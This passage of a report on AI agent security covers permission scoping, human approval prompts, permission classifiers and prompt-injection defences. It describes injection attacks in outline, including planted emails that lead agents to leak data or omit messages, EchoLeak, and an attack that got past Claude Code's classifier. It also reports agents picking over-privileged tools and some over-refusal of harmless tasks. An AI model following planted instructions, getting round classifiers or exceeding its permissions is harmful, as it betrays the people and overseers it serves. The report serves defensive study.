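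The tracker can't approve payments, but it can send carefully worded requests to an agent that can, which makes the agent a confused deputy. As with the subscription renewal, better authentication wouldn't help. The company has to reduce what the agent can do in any one task, for example like this:

| Action | Resource | Limit | Duration | Who may extend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Contract and orders of the supplier in the task | No other suppliers | One hour | Contract owner |
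| Write to the supplier | Contact address on file | Drafts only | One hour | Procurement manager |
| Propose a contract change | The same contract | No changes to the signed version | One hour | Contract owner |
| Request a payment | Payment service | Must match an approved order, up to \$5,000 | One use within ten minutes | Finance manager |
| Change its own permissions | None | Always refused | None | Nobody |

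The delivery tracker also gets its own identity, which lets it return only delivery dates. An attacker who takes it over can still send the agent false text. The agent might then propose a bad contract change, but the contract owner would see it before it took effect. The agent might also request a payment, but the payment service would reject the request unless it matched an order. The attacker couldn't redirect a genuine payment either, as long as the payment service takes the bank details from a supplier record that the agent can't edit.

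The attacker could still get a genuine invoice paid early, or plant a misleading claim in a draft. With a limit of \$5,000 per payment, an agent that can make a hundred payments could still pay out \$500,000, so the payment service also needs a daily limit on the total across all tasks. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

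These limits work only if the systems check them on every call. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component uses those old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check.

### Why job roles fit agents badly

Companies commonly grant access by role, so everyone in accounts payable has the same permissions whichever invoice they are working on. This is a compromise, because changing a person's permissions for every task would take too much staff time, as Noyan (2026) points out in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. An agent with the same role holds permissions for the whole job even when its task is to look up one date, and an attacker who plants an instruction for it can try to use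 all of them.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, as with the customer service agent that could read records and search the web. Reviewers who approve each permission separately will miss this.

The combination can also be spread over several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) considers an agent that can't read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes drawing a graph that links two agents if they exchange messages or if one can write to something the other reads. A reviewer then examines the combined permissions of linked agents. The method is deliberately cautious, because a link means only that one agent could influence another. Parisel illustrates it on a hypothetical company, so it is unclear how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

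Taking a permission away doesn't remove what the agent has already read. An agent might read private code, lose access to it, and then gain permission to post publicly while the code is still in its list of messages. Parkinson and colleagues propose an "elastic" scheme that keeps a history for each session. If the agent has handled both private data and untrusted text, the system blocks all its channels to the outside, even after its permission to read the data has expired. This would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approved an exception. The researchers have tried the scheme only in a short simulation with invented settings.

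Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its job, can add to the excess permissions. If they inherit the parent's full credential, a sub-agent that checks delivery dates can also pay invoices. The parent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task needs. In the elastic scheme, sub-agents also share their parent's history and its budget for extra permissions, so an agent can't gain more access by dividing up its work.

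### Limiting permissions to the task

An agent's task usually arrives as text, unlike most human work, so software can read it and select the permissions the agent needs. Noyan tested this in September 2026 on 600 synthetic tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, out of 15 in total. Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a risk score of 31.

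The system had three layers. The first was a fixed limit that allowed only the permissions of the department's role. The second was a small language model, with 355 million parameters, that read the task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. The third was a set of three rules that removed risky pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests, except in departments whose work required both. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

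The role ceiling reduced the average risk score by 27.9%, from 31 to 22.35. Adding the model's predictions brought it down to 4.85, a total reduction of 84.4%. Only about 0.5 of the remaining score came from permissions the tasks didn't need. This is strong evidence that roles give an agent far more permissions than a typical task requires, at least in a company like the invented one.

But 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. With 100 test tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and reach a precision of at least 0.90, which roughly means that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No version met both conditions. The 84.4% figure also overstates how well the system did, because it counts needed permissions that the system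 wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

A larger model makes one kind of error less often and the other more often. In a direct comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted too few permissions in 11% of tasks, against 21% for the small model, but granted unnecessary ones in 42%, against 23%. A deployer more worried about attacks than interrupted work would therefore prefer the small model, while one with the opposite priority would prefer Claude.

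Some of the errors come from permissions that are too broad. A single permission covered reading any database, however sensitive, and accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk. Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity. Vague requests are harder to fix. "Sort out the problem with this supplier" could mean reading an invoice or issuing a refund, and the model has to guess which before the work begins. An attacker who can influence the task description can also get the model to grant excessive permissions. All of Noyan's tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

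The three rules made no difference while the model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the model, they reduced the risk score of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but were blocked because the role included both. Noyan proposes stopping an agent only when it tries to use the second permission of a pair. This should avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan hasn't tested it.

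### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

An agent may still have several tools that could do the same job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents choose the least powerful one. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary tools and three had more power than the task required. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the database and bypass the checks.

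Six of the 11 models tested used a high-privilege tool too early, before trying all three ordinary tools, in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, stayed below 10%.

These figures mostly describe how agents react to errors. Yang and colleagues made each ordinary tool fail temporarily on the first call, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool before any ordinary tool had failed in only five scenarios, after one had failed in 13 more, and after two had failed in another 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models in October for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Two Qwen models used high-privilege tools in 63% and 57% of scenarios when the ordinary tools failed on the first call, but in only 6%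 and 8% when the ordinary tools worked the first time.

The exact rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v3.2, two of the six models that Yang and colleagues found above 30%, scored 12.9% and 18.6% in the October tests. Neither study covered the newest models. The October study used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write labels for the tools but tested the older Sonnet 4.6.

Those labels gave each tool's type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They cut Qwen3.5-397B's rate of early high-privilege choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. However, the model often just tried every ordinary tool once before turning to a high-privilege one. The share of tasks it completed without any high-privilege tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding instructions to prefer minimal permissions and retry failed tools raised that share to 51.1%.

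Caution can also mean that less work gets done. Without the labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a powerful tool early in just 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is reasonable if someone is there to read the report.

Training models to refuse harmful requests may not stop them from choosing tools with more privileges than a task needs. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at choosing tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27%. That rate is still too high to rely on the agent's choices, so a deployer should withhold tools that a task doesn't need instead of trusting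 the agent to ignore them.

### Eight months in production at Microsoft

Malik and colleagues give a rare account of detailed permissions in daily use. Over eight months, the system they describe controlled more than 20 agents, which together made about 450 operations a day on Microsoft's cloud network. It checks each request at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values the agent supplies, and the circumstances. An agent might be allowed to look up devices but not reconfigure them, and to do so only during an incident, in certain data centres and for no more than ten devices. Most refusals came from the check on supplied values, which suggests that restricting agents only by tool and function would have let many unsuitable requests through.

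Agents can't change the core platform or network devices. If an agent thinks a device needs a repair, it asks for a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written and tested. The agent can still diagnose unfamiliar faults, but it can't improvise the repair.

Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes, and say that the system blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected. The absence of unauthorised writes is partly due to the ban on changes to the most critical systems. A change that the rules allowed but no manager wanted, like the subscription renewal, would presumably count as authorised. By the rule of three, 47 blocks out of 47 are compatible with up to about 6% of such attempts getting through, and the count excludes any that the system failed to detect. The researchers work for Microsoft and evaluated their own system, without a comparison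 group or an outside audit.

The system reportedly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. If each task takes ten operations and refusals are independent, about 3% of tasks would be affected, versus 23% in Noyan's test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft's teams wrote rules for known tools, while Noyan's system had to predict what each new task would need. Checking a request took 3.2 milliseconds on average, which is negligible beside the time a language model takes to respond. Using a language model to set permissions is slower. Noyan cites delays of 0.6 to 1 second before Claude Haiku begins to answer, although Noyan's system needs to consult it only once per task.

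The administrative work is a bigger burden. At first, a central team managed all the permissions, and a typical change took 5.3 days. Microsoft then let the team responsible for each tool write its own rules, with a required review, and the time fell to 0.8 days. Conflicts between rules also fell, from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. A smaller company may not have a team for each tool, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes these teams know enough about security to write sound rules.

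When each agent is tied to a person, the person delegating the work also needs an active session, so an agent may lack the access to investigate a fault at 3 a.m. because everyone has logged off. The company can keep someone on call to start the task, or give the agent a standing credential for emergencies, but an attacker could steal that credential.

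## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Permissions limit what an agent can do. Within those limits, a deployer may still want a person to decide on some actions individually. The usual tool is an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The invoice agent could stop for approval before it opens each file, only before it pays, or never.

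A deployer has five main choices. A person can approve every action, approve a plan before the work starts, or approve only the actions on a list. A separate AI model, called a permission classifier, can allow or block each action instead. Or the agent can run without any approval.

### What people approve

Approving every action takes the most time. If the invoice agent makes ten tool calls per invoice and the company handles 200 invoices a day, someone has to answer 2,000 prompts a day. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 16 seconds per decision on a plain prompt, so 2,000 prompts would take about nine hours. People who face this many prompts start to approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

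Users also turn approval prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of the coding agent's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Even an attentive person can miss a harmful action if the approval prompt shows only the next step. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, so to spot the problem the approver would have to know how the agent made the file.

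Approving a plan takes a single decision, and people seem to give it more thought than individual prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans. The gap doesn't directly measure attention, because most commands are probably safe, and people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. The invoice agent wouldn't have listed the subscription renewal in a plan made before it knew the subscription was about to lapse. Some products therefore request approval twice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin requests approval of its plan and later of the finished code change.

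The deployer can list the actions it considers consequential, and the agent asks for approval only for those. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read anything they have access to and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before they submit a computing job or write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. A list misses actions its author didn't think of, and harmful combinations of actions that are harmless individually.

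A list of actions that need approval also protects poorly if its rules are too loose. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, and blocked only about 40%.

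This group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Seeing about 11 prompts instead of 18 didn't make them more careful. The groups aren't fully comparable, because Yan later added participants to the rules group without random assignment, and people with a "never" rule didn't see prompts for the actions it blocked. Still, many participants used "ask" where a firm rule would have served them better. A "never" on private data would have blocked two of the unrequested actions without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

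Running an agent without approval adds no delay, but permissions and the sandbox are then the only protection. That is reasonable for an agent that can only read a few records and save drafts. With the invoice agent, anything the payment service accepts would go through.

### How a permission classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the best-documented classifier. Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

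The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because programmers can review and revert those edits. The classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions.

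The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the same information again using step-by-step reasoning. If the action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer decides whether to approve its requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing who reviews the requests without giving Codex more permissions.

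Classifiers trade missed dangers against false alarms. In Anthropic's tests from early 2026, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history.

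Actions that go too far are much harder to catch when the request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, and its auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the changes the agent made were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier never checked.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The classifiers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, such as a rule that the agent may delete only the user's own files. A person who didn't know the rules would have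 missed these cases too.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the classifiers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. These results are a strong reason to write down what an agent may do. However, the researchers took their rules from the benchmark's answer key, and a company's own rules will have gaps.

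Written rules didn't remove every error. In one run with the rules in place, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. The subscription renewal could be approved the same way because the sum is modest.

A classifier that reads only the text of a command can also miss what the command does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a standard clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. Their system runs each command in a sandbox, passes the effects to a separate model, and restores the earlier state if that model rejects them. On a benchmark where ordinary-looking tools hid destructive code, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with this system, compared with at least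 35.3% with each of six existing systems. The new system blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. However, it relies on restoring a snapshot, which can't reverse a bank transfer.

### Comparing people with a classifier

Data that Anthropic published in August 2026 include a direct comparison. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was a test but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded the tester's answer.

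The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed level.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have worried about a system that wasn't theirs. Adding a tester behind the classifier would hardly have helped, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

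Anthropic sells Claude Code and designed the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked outside their own projects, and an engineer protecting their employer's database would probably read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for these sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but the 0.4% rate from the earlier tests suggests that this one didn't block everything. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these problems to reverse the ranking for people who click through dozens of prompts.

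The classifier still missed 11% of commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, as Simon Willison points out in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation, especially of the prompt-injection tests that Anthropic published with the same data.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

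This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to manual review for work on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both approval methods work equally well. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

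Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. The study in which people stopped so few dangerous commands didn't test careful review. An engineer who reads a few prompts about a familiar system is in a very different position from a tester who has already answered 50. In its earlier article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

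For payments, neither rate is good enough. In the earlier example of a payment agent without a one-day hold, the company would still lose about \$41 each time it used the agent, even if a classifier caught 89% of wrong payments. OpenAI advises never using a reviewing model as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically, so the payment service has to enforce its own limits.

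### Habituation over months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on people reviewing real work, and the researchers have no stated connection with a seller of agents. They studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public projects on GitHub over seven months in 2025. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, 11,429 reviews in total, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

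The approval rate for agents' changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (It is low partly because many reviews contain only comments.) The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either.

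But reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code because it had improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code could produce the same pattern by giving reviewers less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), another study of people reviewing AI-written code, also found a change in approval behaviour, which looked more like a steady drift than a sudden shift, but no decline in the language of the comments.

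### An approval policy for the invoice agent

An approver needs enough information to make a real decision. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests using one of four interfaces. With a plain prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps cut it to 33%. The share fell to 24% with a fourth interface, which used the same facts but stated the combined consequence in one sentence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

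The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the facts at all. People took twice as long with the fourth interface as with the plain prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. The extra time is practical only if a company asks people to approve few actions.

The following policy for the invoice agent uses invented limits and keeps the one-day hold on payments from the earlier example.

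| Action | Can the company undo it? | Size and destination | Who decides | What the approver must see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice, its order and the supplier's record | No change to undo | One supplier, inside the company | Runs without approval | No prompt, only a log entry |
| Save a proposed match between invoice and order | Yes | One record, inside the company | Runs without approval | No prompt, only a log entry |
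| Pay a matching invoice of up to \$5,000 | Yes, during the hold | Up to \$5,000, to the account on file | Payment service, using fixed rules | No prompt, but a daily list of held payments |
| Pay a matching invoice above \$5,000 | Yes, during the hold | Over \$5,000, to the account on file | Finance manager | Amount, account, order, proof of delivery and recent payments to this supplier |
| Pay an invoice that has no order | Yes, during the hold | Any amount, to the account on file | Manager of the budget that pays | The invoice, who asked for the goods, whether they arrived and any similar invoices |
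| Renew a subscription | Often not until the term ends | Cost of the whole term, under a new contract | Manager with authority to sign | A clear label saying "new commitment", the total cost, the cancellation terms and what happens if it lapses |
| Send a message or file to an outsider | No | All the data it contains, outside the company | Accounts clerk | Full text, actual address, the source of each attachment and the original instruction |
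| Change a supplier's bank details | Rarely, once money has gone out | All future payments, to a new account | An employee makes the change, never the agent | Old and new accounts, the source of the request and a phone number already on file |

The agent can pay small matching invoices without a person's approval because the payment service checks the order, the account and the daily total, and staff have a day to cancel. Yan suggests a similar delay for reversible actions in general. The subscription renewal needs approval whatever it costs, because it is a new commitment. As in the procurement example, the agent can't edit the bank details that the payment service uses.

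If 180 of the day's 200 invoices match an order and fall below the limit, a person needs to review about 20. At five minutes each, this takes less than two hours, compared with nine hours to answer a prompt for every tool call.

The details in each approval prompt should come from the payment service and other trusted records. If the agent wrote the description, a planted instruction could make it describe a raw data file as a summary. Each approval should apply only to the exact amount, account and invoice shown, so the agent has to ask again if any of them changes. Parkinson and colleagues note that approval decisions rarely take account of the access an agent already has. The prompt for an outgoing message should therefore also list the records the agent has opened, since it could leak them.

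The company could add a classifier to detect unusual automatic payments. The classifier should be able to stop a payment and send it to a person, but not to approve anything the fixed rules forbid.

The company can also test its approvers, as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally planting a fake request that they should refuse and that can't go through even if they approve it. This would show whether people are still reading the prompts, but a few correct refusals prove little, because the rule of three applies to approvers as well as agents.

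## Protecting an agent from planted instructions and compromised tools

An approval policy governs what happens to the invoice agent's requests, but anyone who can e-mail the company can influence which requests the agent makes. To carry out this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker only has to write something the agent will read, and doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the payment service.

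### Why prompt injection persists

As David C pointed out, a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Developers label each part's source and train the model to give the user's words more weight. But the labels are part of the same text, and the extra weight is only a learned tendency, so an outsider who finds the right wording can override it. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mix trusted and untrusted text this way.

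Clearer labels wouldn't be enough, because a useful agent has to act on some of what it reads. If an email that appears to come from a supplier says "please quote order 4471 in your reply", the agent should include the number. If the email says "please send your reply to our new address", complying might send confidential terms to a thief. The two requests look alike, and nothing in the text proves who wrote them.

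Attackers can also reuse a planted instruction that works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

The security company Gray Swan ran a large public test of these attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

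To succeed, an attack usually also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, an e-mail assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary, so a user who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect anything. Participants had an advantage over most real attackers, because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call to target.

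### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent can leak a company's data to an outsider if it can access private data, read text that outsiders can write, and send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The customer service agent that could open records and search the web had all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak, although a planted instruction may still do other damage.

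| What the deployer removes | For example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent sees only public product pages | Make it send spam or false claims in the company's name |
| Untrusted text | The agent reads only records that staff wrote themselves | Very little, unless staff paste in an outsider's text |
| The way out | The agent can save drafts but can't send, search or open links | Spoil the drafts, or any records the agent can edit |

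This rule covers only leaks. An attacker who wants the invoice agent to pay a false invoice doesn't need any private data to leave the company.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security discovered in 2025, had all three ingredients. Copilot is an assistant that can search an organisation's e-mails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines the attack. An outsider sent an e-mail containing instructions. Copilot retrieved the e-mail, followed the instructions, collected other data from the organisation and put it into an outgoing request that the attacker could observe. The victim didn't have to click on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system.

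Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service it hosts and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

The repair covered one product, but the same combination turned up elsewhere. In June 2025, researchers reported a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an e-mail could make the agent put data from the inbox into a web address and then visit that address. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own network. The provider fixed the flaw in early August, and there was no evidence of a public campaign against users.

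### Training the model to resist

Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and the best models are now much harder to fool. Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark and ran it on newer models. According to Anthropic's system card, an attacker succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. For most models from other developers, the 15-attempt rate is between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 does worst when it operates a computer through the screen, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 4.1% of the time.

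These figures probably make the models look safer than they are, because the attackers wrote the attacks for other models. Anthropic leaves out models that the attackers targeted directly, since those typically do worse on the benchmark. Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September, the results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the model's rate was 4.8%, although other changes to the test may explain part of the increase.

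Automated attackers could do even better than human ones. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to search for injections and tested it on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition that it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

Rewording an attack can also defeat this training. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested SecAlign, a method for training models to resist injection, and 32.5% of reworded attacks succeeded.

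Training a model to be wary may also make it refuse legitimate work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. They suspect that the model associates the benchmark's environment with attacks, so it may refuse much less often in real work.

### Screening text and actions

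A deployer can also use a separate model to screen the text an agent reads, the actions it proposes, or both. In Claude Code, a probe checks web pages, files and tool results. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context before the agent sees the result. A permission classifier then checks the actions the agent proposes.

Meta's LlamaFirewall works in a similar way, with one model that looks for injections and another that checks whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. VentureBeat reports that together they reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

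Developers can improve a screen by testing it against simulated attacks. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and then strengthened its permission classifier. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

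Screening takes extra computation at every step and sometimes blocks legitimate work. Two screens are better than one. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both. But an attacker who can experiment will look for wording that gets past both, so the misses are no longer independent and more than 1% get through.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared coding agents with and without their permission classifiers. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

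| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the classifier | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. OpenAI's Auto-review had much more to stop, and it prevented roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

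The comparison between the companies also has problems. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so each model in the results faced attacks designed for a different one. It also used its own browser connection, which lacks the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, and Codex did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, which might change the Codex figure. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar weakness from OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-5.6 resisted direct attacks well but did worse when they arrived through tools and outside content.

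If the attempts are independent, no successes in 720 attempts puts the true success rate below about $3/720$, or 0.4%, by the rule of three. They probably aren't independent, because an attack that fails once against a model is likely to fail the next nine times too. If the repeats add no information, the test amounts to 72 trials and the bound is $3/72$, or about 4%.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger reports that it worked about 80% of the time against Claude Code with the classifier switched on. In a few cases, the classifier stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code. This doesn't contradict the zero in 720, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that would work on this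 system, as a serious attacker would.

### Separating instructions from data

Training and screening make it less likely that untrusted text will mislead the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. If a clerk asks for a reply to a supplier's dispute, it could work as follows:

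1. A planning model sees the clerk's request and the list of tools, but not the supplier's e-mail. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, finds the invoice number in it, looks up that invoice and saves a draft reply.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs the invoice number, it passes the e-mail to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value keeps its labels.
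4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. It might refuse, for example, to put one supplier's prices in a message to another.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to the system, explains that an injection that reaches the second model can change a value but can't give the planning model instructions. A malicious e-mail could therefore make the agent look up the wrong invoice or put a false claim in the draft. It couldn't make the agent send a contract to a stranger, because the program has no step that sends anything. *The Framing Gap* tested a simplified version of this design, and none of the reworded attacks succeeded.

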